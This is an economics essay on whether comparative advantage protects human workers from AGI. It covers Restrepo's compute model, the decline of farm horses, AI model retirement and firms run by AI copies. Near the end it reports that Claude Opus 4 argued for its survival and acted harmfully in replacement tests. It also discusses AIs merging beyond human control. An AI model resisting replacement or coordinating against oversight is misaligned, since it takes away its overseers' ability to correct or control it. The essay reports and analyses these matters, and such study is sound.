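*Q* is now the total stock of compute, and *A* is the output that one unit of it adds. *H*₁ is the number of people with the first type of skill. CEU₁, their "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace one of them in the task where that takes the most compute. These people do best by specialising in that task, and their wage is *A* × CEU₁. More machines could make each worker more valuable before AGI, but compute and human skill now add together, so more compute does not raise wages.

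This settles much of the argument between Smith and his readers. As compute grows from 100 to 400 units, its price falls from 0.5 to 0.25, as the reader with the stock-trading example would expect. Beyond 400 units, the price stops falling. Returns diminish when only one use of compute expands, but when all kinds of work expand together, each additional unit is as useful as the one before. Compute therefore keeps a positive opportunity cost however much of it there is, as Smith said, and so does human work.

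Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and gives a human brain the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At those rates, all the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. For labour's share to fall to half, they would have to match all 8 billion people, so computing capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold, or double 16 to 23 times. The speed of a brain is only a crude guide to the compute that AI would need to do a person's job. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make labour's share negligible whichever brain figure is used.

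### Why the larger partner makes everything

In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his paper, Restrepo considers the objection that people and AI are like two countries, so each should specialise in what it is relatively good at. In his example, AI would make bread and people would make wine. He replies by asking what use a world full of bread would be without any wine.

If AI made only bread in the example, 6,000 units of compute would produce 6,000 units of bread, but the economy would still have only 100 units of wine. Output would be about 775 instead of 1,600. Wine would be so scarce that a worker would earn 3.9, while the 4 units of compute that could replace that worker would be worth only about 0.26. Owners of compute would quickly move some of it from bread to wine.

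Ricardo's theorem does not rule this out. Restrepo notes that with two countries and two goods, the theorem requires only one country to specialise. If the other is much larger, it makes both goods, as the frontier model did with plans and tests, and its own costs determine their relative price. In the bread-and-wine economy, people still make only wine because they have a comparative advantage in it, but that advantage does not stop computing power from making wine too.

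At that price the larger partner, like the competing frontier operators, gains nothing from trade. With 6,000 units of compute, the owners of compute earn 1,500 and the workers earn 100. Without workers, the owners could make bread and wine themselves and still have 1,500. Without AI, the workers would have only 50. The workers receive the whole gain from trade, so the terms are as good for them as they can be, but the owners lose nothing if the workers leave. Restrepo's title refers to this change. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI their work would not be missed.

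These are competitive prices. If the owners of compute could act together, they might pay less and keep part of the gain. They would then have some reason to keep trading, but they could gain at most 50, the difference between what workers produce with trade and what they produce alone.

### When wages rise or fall

More compute leaves the wage unchanged, but better algorithms may lower it. Suppose AI now needs only 2 units of compute to make wine, while bread still takes 1. Each worker then saves half as much compute as before, and although each unit of compute produces more, the wage falls from 1 to about 0.7. If AI instead becomes twice as efficient at making both goods, the wage stays at 1. In this economy, the wage depends only on the ratio between the amounts of compute AI needs for the two goods, just as the gain from trade between the frontier model and the small model depended only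 on their opportunity costs. If bread and wine take AI the same amount of compute, the wage is 0.5, the same as without AI.

Wages may grow if AI also does research. In a second version of the model, Restrepo assigns part of the compute to science, which makes all production more efficient. His formula for output then multiplies both compute and human skill by the level of technology, so wages rise with technology. If technology grows in proportion to compute, ten times as much compute eventually means wages ten times as high and output a hundred times as high. Labour's share still tends towards zero, but the outcome is closer to the well-paid future that Smith described. The fixed wage in the table therefore assumes no other technical progress.

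Supplementary work that is left to people can give them stable jobs, but it doesn't remove the ceiling on their wages. People keep this work only as long as they do it for less than the compute would cost. Suppose replacing a potter would take compute worth $100 an hour. If potters earn $60, nobody will use AI to make pots, but if demand pushes their pay above $100, somebody will.

Wages can rise much higher for a time if AI cannot yet do some essential task. Suppose AI cannot make wine until there are 6,000 units of compute. By then a winemaker earns 3.9, but the wage falls to 1 as soon as AI learns to make wine. Restrepo calls this a transition in which algorithms are the constraint. If compute is the constraint, wages approach their final level gradually. Smith describes a similar collapse in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which human labour becomes a poor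 substitute for machines as soon as they take over the last task. In both models, wages do not fall all the way to zero.

### Work that stays expensive for AI

Bara (2025) argues in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that physical work could prevent labour's share from vanishing. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, can be very hard for computers, while mathematics and logic take relatively little computing. Restrepo's model already allows tasks to differ in how much compute they require, though Bara describes this as a departure from it. Bara's model differs by letting some essential physical tasks require infinite compute, or by letting compute stop growing.

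If AI can never do an essential physical task, people remain the only source of it, as the winemakers are before AI learns their trade. In a version of the model where half of all spending always goes to physical work, labour's share of income settles at half, and wages grow with output.

If replacing human work requires a very large but finite amount of computing power, the result is only delayed. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ operations, ten million times as many as an hour of mental work. Compute starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22 per cent annually. AI takes over mental work after about 11.5 years but does not begin to take over physical work until year 92. Between those dates, labour receives about half of all income. Bara's table puts labour's share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17 per cent. If compute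 doubled every year instead, AI would begin to take over physical work after about 27 years.

Bara suggests that limits on energy or on how fast robots can react might make the cost of some physical tasks infinite. But people do these tasks with limited energy, so it is hard to see why no machine ever could. An extremely high cost is more plausible, and it could still matter a great deal to anyone working in the next few decades.

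Some work might also be impossible to replace because people want humans to do it. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to Restrepo's paper, gives the example of sport, where people want to watch human struggle and achievement. Restrepo replies that sport and art compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that things people value for cultural reasons are unlikely to be bottlenecks. He remarks that the American football star Tom Brady would be poor in Colombia. Even if everyone valued some human art without limit, only a few performers would become rich from it.

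But a broader preference for human service could matter more. Restrepo's doubling assumption covers what people want as well as what they can produce, so the mix of things they buy stays the same as they get richer. Thompson and colleagues point out that in reality spending shifts towards services such as healthcare, education and entertainment. If people insist on a human for some of these, human work could take a growing share of their spending. Smith's $2,000 appointment depends on something like this preference, since a patient who is happy with an AI doctor will not pay more than the AI costs.

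### Slower compute and today's wages

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but someone has to pay for it. Thompson and colleagues cite data showing that annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 per cent between 1994 and 2004 to 8 per cent between 2008 and 2013. The graphics processors that run AI kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If efficiency stops improving, doubling the world's compute doubles its cost, and building enough to replace people may no longer be worthwhile. In the bread-and-wine economy, if compute stopped at 300 units, people would remain the only winemakers and keep half of all income.

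Better algorithms can offset slower progress in chips. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, compared with a 45-fold increase from more efficient hardware. In Restrepo's model, halving the compute needed for every task has the same effect on output and labour's share as doubling the stock of compute. If algorithms keep improving, a limit on compute therefore protects wages less than Smith's argument suggests. It would protect them most if algorithms and hardware both improved more slowly. People might also keep some tasks that AI can already do. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which estimates that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

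They are also less confident than Restrepo that workers will benefit. Restrepo proves that total wages are at least as high with AGI as without any automation. If wages were lower, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce more by working in the old way. In the bread-and-wine economy, each worker in such a group would earn 0.5 in the zone and 1 outside it.

But today's workers already use much automation, and some earn a premium because machines can do everything in their field except their own part. These workers are more like the winemakers who earned 3.9 before AI could make wine. If their wage fell to 1, they would be better off than in a world without machines, but much worse off than just before the fall. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also doubt that workers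 would keep receiving the full value of what they contribute if a few owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

Restrepo's guarantee also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If production also needs land or rare minerals, people in the zone without AGI would have to compete with the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails for wages. It still holds for the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources. Income from land could more than make up for a landowner's lost wages, but people without such property would have only their wages, which might not cover the cost of living.

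## Horses, retired models and the case for replacement

In Restrepo's model, people's work always has some value, but that value may be less than the cost of keeping a person alive. Working horses are often cited as a warning. American farms depended heavily on them in 1910, but by 1960 farmers had given up nearly all of them, even though horses could still do some jobs reasonably well.

### The decline of the working horse

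Engines did little harm to horses' employment at first. The online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways ruined the coach trade between Liverpool and Manchester, where the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But the railways also created work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. Between 1851 and 1901, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled.

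The internal combustion engine eventually took over almost everything horses did. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the peak number of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million.

Tractors took decades to replace horses, partly because early models could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could do both came out in 1924. Even in 1940, about 19 per cent of farms had both tractors and draft animals, and fewer than 5 per cent had tractors alone. Animals also became cheaper to keep as tractors spread, since the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930.

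The horses that remained did a small amount of light work. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) found that two-thirds of the farms still using horses or mules in 1956 worked them for fewer than ten days a year.

Slaughter accounts for only part of the decline. In 1940 the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 314,000, and federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000 for animal food. At that stage the population seems to have shrunk mainly because farmers did not replace old animals. By 1956 the number slaughtered equalled almost half of that year's decline.

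Horse numbers later recovered, though estimates vary. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in 1999, while *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007) gives a figure of ten million. Olmstead and Rhode note that people keep almost all of them for recreation.

### Work that does not pay for the feed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses horses to illustrate the limits of Ricardo's law. He writes that the law does not imply that "Horses won't get sent to glue factories after cars roll out."

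*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse adds to a farm's output even though a tractor is better at both jobs. In a day the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. Suppose a farmer has 3 acres to plough each day and sells any spare capacity as haulage. The tractor alone can plough all 3 acres and still haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30.

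The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day. If it costs as much to keep as 12 ton-miles of haulage earns, the farmer is better off without it. The horse still has its comparative advantage, because opportunity cost measures what else it could do with its day, not what it costs to keep. Ricardo could ignore that cost because England's workers have to eat whether or not England trades with Portugal, whereas a farmer can avoid it by not keeping a horse.

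A person's wage can also fall below the cost of living, and rich countries already support some people with severe disabilities for this reason.

AI could also make the things people need cheaper, but cheaper hay did not keep horses from being replaced. When a reader asked why, the horse essay's author suggested that the other costs of keeping a horse had not fallen in the same way. A horse also needs a stable, a vet and a lot of the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 760 million hours a year on animal care. For people, the equivalent might be rent. If AI made food almost free but left land as scarce as before, a low wage might cover food but not housing.

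In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sherrinford objects to using horses as evidence about trade. Sherrinford argues that horses never traded with their owners, because they did not own themselves and could not choose to leave. Ricardo's theory compares trading with being left alone, which was not an option for horses.

This is right about the theory, but it offers people limited comfort. Owning yourself lets you turn down a bad wage, but you still need something to live on. A horse that owned a few acres of good grass could have survived being replaced by a tractor, and a person with a farm could also live without a wage. Someone with no land or savings who refused to trade would starve.

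### What people have that horses lacked

In *What About The Horses?* (2025), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok expects people to do better than horses did, partly because horses and engines were close to perfect substitutes, whereas people and AI are not. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Tabarrok thinks engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, while AI's lead over people will be huge in some tasks and small in others. People can then specialise where the lead is small, so each person produces more as AI spreads. Tabarrok adds that producing more does not by itself guarantee higher wages, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

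The history of the tractor fits this poorly. Engines took over ploughing long before weeding, which would not have happened if they had been equally superior at everything. By Csorba's figures, farmers in 1956 still used horses to sow about 12 per cent of the land they sowed with corn and cotton planters, but only 2 per cent of the land they sowed with grain drills. Horses seem to have kept a comparative advantage in some jobs until farmers stopped using them, but it was too small to cover the cost of keeping them.

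Tabarrok's point that people own the AI companies and will spend the profits is harder to dismiss. He points out that searching for information has become far cheaper, and that people spend the savings on things like restaurants and healthcare, where much of the work is still human, rather than on more searching. Mechanised farming also made society richer, but that money went mostly to goods and services that horses could not provide.

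But people without shares or land still depend on what the owners choose to buy. Tabarrok accepts that the argument could fail if people came to spend most of their income on status goods in virtual worlds, which only AI could make. He also worries that AI might stop getting smarter while robots improve. Fairly expensive robots with human-level intelligence could then replace many workers without making society much richer.

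His remaining argument is that people can use new technology, and a horse can't drive a tractor. Farmers still earn a living although food is cheap, because machines let each of them produce so much. How far this helps depends on what else the machines can do. Replying to a reader, the author of the horse essay sketched a small model of the problem:

*Y* = *A*₁ × *L*^α × *K*₁^(1−α) + *A*₂ × *K*₂

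*Y* is total output and *L* is the number of workers. *K*₁ is the equipment that people work with, and *K*₂ is equipment that works on its own. *A*₁ and *A*₂ measure how good the technology is in each case, and α is usually taken to be about two-thirds. Owners move equipment between the two uses until it earns the same in both. The wage is then proportional to

*A*₁^(1/α) / *A*₂^((1−α)/α)

Better tools for people raise the wage, and better automation lowers it by drawing equipment away from workers. With α at two-thirds, the wage holds steady if the tools people use improve a third as fast as full automation. If those tools improve by 2 per cent a year and full automation by 10 per cent, the wage falls by nearly 2 per cent a year. In Restrepo's model, wages stop rising but do not fall when compute grows, because workers need no equipment that could be more productive elsewhere.

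### Ricardo on capital that moves

Ricardo knew that his result depended on resources staying where they were. In the chapter *On Foreign Trade*, he observed that capital would quickly move from London to Yorkshire if it earned more there, but that it does not move so easily from England to Portugal. Owners worry about the safety of money they cannot watch, and few want to live under "a strange government and new laws". Ricardo said he would be sorry to see these feelings weaken.

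Ricardo thought it would be best to make both goods in Portugal if capital and labour could move freely, and his figures show how much labour this would save. Suppose England and Portugal together want two units of each good. They need 390 men if each country supplies itself and 360 if they specialise and trade. If Portugal makes everything, they need only 340, provided that workers who move there become as productive as the Portuguese. Ricardo said that English capitalists and consumers in both countries would benefit, but he did not mention English workers who stayed behind.

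In a later chapter, on machinery, Ricardo considers what happens to such workers. He imagines employing 100 men on a farm and discovering that the food of 50 of them would produce a larger harvest if he gave it to horses. If the extra harvest more than covered the interest on the price of the horses, he would make the switch. The 50 men would be out of work unless his income rose enough for him to employ them as well. They might still have a comparative advantage over horses in many jobs, but the farmer would choose between them based only on which produced more from the same food.

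A century later, the same comparison favoured tractors over horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Growing feed for horses and mules, on and off farms, took 93 million acres in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and turned most of the horses' pasture over to cattle. Tractors had other costs, including about $1.1 billion for fuel and lubrication in 1955, but they did not need cropland for feed.

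A reader of *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* expects people to face this comparison too, arguing that at some point leaving land and goods in human hands will cost more than turning them into infrastructure for AI. If AI's owners have to buy the land, the people who sell it will at least be paid, perhaps very well, but their tenants will not.

### A test for replacement

The opening example of two AI models can show exactly when replacement is worthwhile. In an hour, the frontier model can write 10 plans or run 20 tests, and the small model can write 1 plan or run 10 tests. Each model has 100 hours.

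Now suppose that one person owns both models and that either can run on the other's hardware. An hour of the frontier model takes *k* times as much hardware as an hour of the small one. The small model writes 1 plan or runs 10 tests in an hour. Given the same hardware for that hour, the frontier model would write 10/*k* plans or run 20/*k* tests. It therefore produces more plans if *k* is below 10, and runs more tests if *k* is below 2. If *k* is below 2, it does more of either task with the same hardware, so the owner should switch the small model off.

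The table shows how many plans the owner can get along with 1,500 test runs.

| *k* | Hardware stays where it is | Small model switched off | Best use of all the hardware | Which models run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 750 | 917 | 917 | Frontier only |
| 2 | 750 | 750 | 750 | Either arrangement |
| 4 | 750 | 500 | 875 | Both |
| 12 | 750 | 333 | 1,150 | Small only |

When *k* is 4, the owner does better by giving the small model more hardware, so that extra copies can run the 500 tests the frontier model had been running. When *k* is 12, the owner should replace the frontier model with small ones. The frontier model is still faster at everything, but the twelve small models that could run on its hardware would write more plans.

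In general, let *f* be the frontier model's hourly output in some task and *s* the small model's. The small model deserves hardware for that task only if

*k* > *f*/*s*

and it survives if this holds for at least one task that the owner needs done. This is a test of absolute advantage, measured per unit of hardware. Opportunity costs have dropped out of it. They decided who did what when each model was stuck with its own 100 hours, and here nobody is stuck.

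The test also weakens Tabarrok's argument about substitutes. The two models are far from perfect substitutes, since the frontier model's lead is tenfold in one task but only twofold in tests. The small model therefore has a clear comparative advantage in tests, yet it still loses its hardware when *k* is 1.5.

Small models are often worth the hardware they run on. In Gu and Lin's experiments with Delegent, the frontier model Sol cost 50 times as much as the 27B helper per token of new input and 8 times as much per token of output. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to hardware costs. But if hardware costs are in similar proportion, Sol would have to search the same code with less than an eighth as many tokens as the helper to justify taking over the helper's chips. Replacing Sol with the helper wouldn't be worthwhile either, because Sol solves tasks that the helper can't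 solve at all, and no saving in hardware makes up for that.

A small model is even safer from replacement on a machine that can't run anything bigger. The 2-billion-parameter helper fits on a laptop, but a frontier model doesn't. The laptop can't be switched to running the frontier model, just as Ricardo's Englishman won't move to Portugal, so the original argument for trade applies again as long as the laptop's owner has nothing better to run on it.

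### Why AI companies retire models

An AI company faces the same calculation when it releases a new model, because its old models occupy chips that the new one could use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists the status of every Claude model, says the company retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Requests to a retired model fail.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. This is probably because a server has to hold a model in memory before answering even one request, so a model with few users still ties up hardware. Horses similarly had to be fed on days when they did no work.

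An old model is in a weaker position than the small model in the example, because its successor may need no more hardware. If *k* is 1, a successor that is even slightly better at everything should get all the hardware, no matter how much its lead varies between tasks. The successor doesn't have to be a frontier model. Anthropic now recommends the small Haiku 4.5 to users of Claude 1, its main model in early 2023.

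Small models seem to last longer. Haiku 3 stayed in service nine months longer than the mid-sized Sonnet 3, and Haiku 3.5 outlasted Sonnet 3.5 by almost four months. Haiku 4.5 was still active at the start of December 2026, just after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5. This is what the test predicts if small models take up less hardware, but there are only three pairs. Anthropic has also released new Sonnets more often than new Haikus, so each Sonnet had a successor sooner.

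OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how much demand matters. The company withdrew it from the ChatGPT app in August 2025, restored it for paying users after they protested, and withdrew it again in February 2026. The Decoder reported that by then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day, though Fortune (2026) estimated that this could still mean about 100,000 people. OpenAI said that retiring older models allowed it to focus on improving the ones most people use, which suggests that staff time was scarce as well as chips.

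In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI told developers that they could keep using the models retired from the app through its API, where they pay for what they use. OpenAI also kept GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT for a time, but only for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Techzine quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4.5 takes "a lot of GPUs" to run.

A few old models remain available because some people want those particular models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its app and, on request, to developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the reasons, which have little to do with how well the model works. Users and researchers were fond of its character, which Anthropic describes as sensitive, playful and given to philosophical monologues. Some GPT-4o users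 were also fond of that model's warmth. A newer model can be better at every task without replacing the one they miss, just as a car doesn't replace a horse for someone who likes riding. Anthropic has not promised to keep other retired models available in the same way.

Retirement is also less final for a model than it was for a horse. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, which it calls a low-cost step. It hopes to make past models available again one day. Until then, a stored model needs no chips to run on, whereas horses and people need food even when they aren't working.

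Replacement can do harm that the hardware calculation leaves out. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it was about to be replaced, and acted harmfully when the test left it no other way to avoid replacement. The company treats this as a safety risk and, more tentatively, as a sign that retirement could matter to the models. It now interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences. When Opus 3 asked for somewhere to publish its thoughts, Anthropic gave it a newsletter. But Anthropic does not commit to acting on these preferences, and it owns the chips. Sherrinford's objection about horses therefore applies to Claude too, since a model that cannot refuse or leave is not a trading partner in Ricardo's sense.

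## One AI in place of many

Anthropic directs its models instead of trading with them, just as managers in any company direct much of the work. If one company used copies of a single AI to run most of the economy, instructions could replace trade almost everywhere. How likely this is depends on what limits the size of firms.

Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, noted that a workman who changes departments usually does so because he was ordered to, not because prices changed. Economists taught that prices direct production, so Coase asked why firms exist. The main reason is that using a market costs money, because a buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer makes one contract, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. The employer can decide the details later, which is useful when nobody knows yet what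 will need doing.

Coase also asked why one big firm does not produce everything. As a firm grows, each additional transaction tends to cost more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market or leaving it to another firm.

Suppose a firm spends $10 on searching and bargaining for each job it buys on the market, and *n*/10 dollars on management for the *n*th job it organises itself. It organises 100 jobs itself, because beyond that the market is cheaper. If AI halves the cost of management, the firm organises 200. If AI instead halves the cost of using the market, the firm organises 50, and if AI halves both costs, it stays at 100. Much of the disagreement about AI and firms is about which cost will fall further.

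### Workers who all want the same thing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AI would remove most of the management costs that limit the size of firms. Large firms already have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output. Two monopolies can also gain by merging, because they stop overcharging each other.

Suppose one firm makes all the chips, at $20 each, and another puts one in each computer it makes and has no other costs. Nobody would pay $100 for a computer, and each dollar off that price brings in one more buyer. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most, chips sell for $60 and computers for $80. The firms sell 20 computers and earn $1,200 between them. If they merge, they sell 40 computers at $60 and earn $1,600.

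In human firms, conflicts of interest reduce such gains. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own. Employees may avoid work or hide bad news, so the firm has to pay for monitoring, and Wei Dai says these costs grow faster than the number of people. If every worker were a copy of an AI loyal to the same chief executive, the copies could ask each other for information and expect honest answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already pointed out in *Superintelligence* that such an organisation would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach.

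Wei Dai saw no reason based on efficiency why copies of one AGI should not control everything. Some countries might therefore put their whole economy under one AGI and outcompete those that did not.

In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but objected that passing on information takes effort even when everyone shares the same goals. In his experience of large companies, the problem was that the plan was too big and complex to understand easily, not that people were disloyal. Wei Dai replied that a firm could run its divisions almost like separate companies, with a chief executive who intervenes only when coordinating them would add value. The economist Robin Hanson had described this arrangement. Handling information should take little more effort in such a firm than in separate companies, so it would not stop the firm from growing.

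Shah then worried that a division without competitors could become inefficient, with no better supplier to replace it. Separate accounts would expose a division that lost money, but a monopoly can be wasteful and still make a profit. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Wei Dai remained somewhat uncertain, partly because Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly.

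The argument also assumes that the copies are loyal. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that developers can't be sure what goals an AI has learned. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out as different people's might.

Loyal copies of one AGI can still specialise. Wei Dai compares them with emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of human brains. A firm that used the best emulation for each task would have workers with different values, but copies of one AGI could probably train for different jobs and keep the same goals. They would then have different opportunity costs, and the firm would gain from dividing work between them as Ricardo described, though one owner would receive the whole gain and no copy would need to persuade another to take part.

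Shah expected competition law to keep companies from growing this large, and was more worried about governments. Wei Dai replied that countries which resisted centralisation could lose influence to those that accepted it. But Wei Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning against predicting the future from theory.

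### What a weaker AI would need before merging

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, also from 2019, Wei Dai considered AIs that start with different goals. They might merge into one agent by combining their utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes by how much an agent wants them. A simple way to combine them is a weighted sum:

*U* = (1 − *w*) × *U*₁ + *w* × *U*₂

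*U*₁ is the stronger AI's utility function, *U*₂ is the weaker one's, and *w* is the weight the merged agent gives to the weaker AI's goals.

The two AIs would have to agree on the weight *w*, much as traders have to agree on a price. Suppose the stronger AI controls 90 units of resources and the weaker one controls 10, and merging saves enough on bargaining and security to raise the total to 110. If each AI values resources logarithmically, so that each additional unit matters less to it, the merged agent will spend a share *w* of its resources on the weaker AI's goals. The weaker AI gains if *w* is above 9.1 per cent and the stronger one gains if it is below 18.2 per cent, so both gain from any weight in between.

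But a weight does not always guarantee a share of the resources. If each AI values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, the weighted sum is highest when all the resources go to the goal with the larger weight. A weaker AI that had accepted a weight of 15 per cent would get nothing. It should ask instead for a fixed share of the resources, or for an agreed chance of getting all of them.

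The weaker AI also needs proof that the merged agent will keep the agreement, because after the merger it can no longer withdraw. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance of being cheated, it needs a promised share of at least 13.6 per cent to expect as much as it has now. If it thinks the chance is one in two, it needs 18.2 per cent, which is the most the stronger AI would offer. If it thinks cheating is any more likely, no share makes the merger worthwhile for both. Trade requires less trust because the parties can exchange a little at a time and stop if one cheats.

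AIs might get such proof by reading each other's source code. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Tennenholtz showed that two programs can cooperate even in a single round if each is written to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, because a player who changes their program to betray the other loses the other's cooperation.

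This works because checking that two programs are identical is easy. A newly merged AI's goals are much harder to check, since nobody can reliably read them from a neural network's billions of parameters. The weaker AI is at a particular disadvantage if the stronger one understands the new design better.

Human control may also prevent AIs from merging. Wei Dai argued that an AI designed to let people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that didn't allow this. If merging makes AIs more competitive, safe AIs would be at a disadvantage.

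Merging could also weaken the legal protection of those left out. Hanson suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, like retirees in a foreign country, if the robots used the same law among themselves as they did with people. Wei Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace with each other. The same argument would apply to a weaker AI that stayed outside the merger.

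### Trade as a workaround

Wei Dai asked how separate AIs might combine. In *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asks why they would stay separate enough to need trade. The essay responds to personal views expressed by Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind.

In *Séb Krier* (2025), Krier doubted that a single genius model would do all the work, because running models costs money and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Krier also thought people overrate individual intelligence, since most innovations come from cooperation and competition. In *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, including Krier, proposed that general intelligence may first appear in groups of less capable agents with complementary skills.

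In a later interview, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, so a separate layer of software close to the customer may be more efficient than one giant model that has to infer everything. He also considered it wasteful to use an enormous model for simple questions, but he did not expect complete decentralisation, because companies like Walmart gain so much from their size.

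Gietelink Oldenziel sees cooperation between individuals as a workaround for human limits. A lawyer can't copy years of experience into a colleague's head, but an AI might copy what it has learned to another AI in moments. Prices exist because knowledge about what people want and can produce is scattered, and contracts exist because people can't directly verify each other's promises. A unified mind that could observe all its own parts would need neither prices nor contracts, just as the two halves of a brain don't have to trade.

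The essay points out that the same few frontier models are best at almost everything AI can do, and that they soon overtake specialised models. This concerns only absolute advantage, so it does not refute Ricardo. The claim that one AI can absorb the abilities of others is a stronger argument against trade, because if it were true, there would be nobody left to trade with.

Gietelink Oldenziel bases this claim on idealised mathematical models such as Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs. In a simpler version, we average the probabilities that a thousand programs assign to a sequence of events. The average predicts almost as well as the best program, falling behind by at most about 10 bits in total on the usual measure of error, however long the sequence is. But calculating the average requires running all thousand programs, which takes a lot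 of compute. This supports Krier's point about the cost of running models.

A unified AI's compute would still have an opportunity cost, and the AI might use internal prices to decide how to allocate it. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a market-inspired system for organising groups of individually limited agents. Internal prices can help allocate work, but they don't divide any gains when the same owner is on both sides of a trade.

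### Copies with different knowledge

Several readers of Gietelink Oldenziel's essay doubted that AIs could share knowledge so easily. One argued that even a very capable model needs to know about its particular job, so copies given different information become specialists. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that most of what a worker knows is common to the profession and AI will already know it. The rest is probably small, since people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years. A single model could learn about many jobs and switch between them.

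Another reader pointed out that a model can accept copied text only until its context is full. If models instead learn by changing their weights, new lessons may overwrite old ones. Copies that learn separately might also become so different that one can't use what another has learned. By the end of the exchange, the main question was whether important new knowledge would grow faster than one model could absorb it. Sharing is still far from perfect, as the costly handovers from Haiku to Opus showed.

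Readers also raised the problem of trust. One compared learned skills to software libraries, which anyone can copy but which take a lot of work to integrate and may contain hidden dangers. Another expected AIs that learn to scam to cheat other AIs too, no matter how general their intelligence. These objections apply more to AIs with different goals than to copies loyal to one owner, so they are a bigger problem for merging than for Wei Dai's firm of copies.

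Private information is a stronger reason to keep AIs separate. One reader's examples were internal company documents, users' preferences and an AI's hidden reasoning. Two rival banks may use the same model, but neither wants the other's copy to have access to its plans.

In Project Deal's real market, copies of a single model traded with each other because they acted for different people. The two halves of a brain belong to the same person, so they don't trade. Even AIs that are alike or can share what they know will stop trading only if they have the same owner, or owners who agree to pool their interests.

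### The case for larger firms

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI, though he is only 25 per cent sure that such firms will work roughly this way. In his example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" learns from everything the copies see and sends out specialised copies. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for the mega-Sundar, because a single better strategic decision could be worth billions.

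Patel expects such firms to be much larger than today's, but not necessarily to merge into one. A firm's internal plans need an outside test, which market profits and losses provide. Without it, a giant company's plans could gradually stop matching what customers want. Patel also points out that shareholders would know far less than the AI running their company. The principal-agent problem would then disappear between workers and managers but get worse between the company and its owners.

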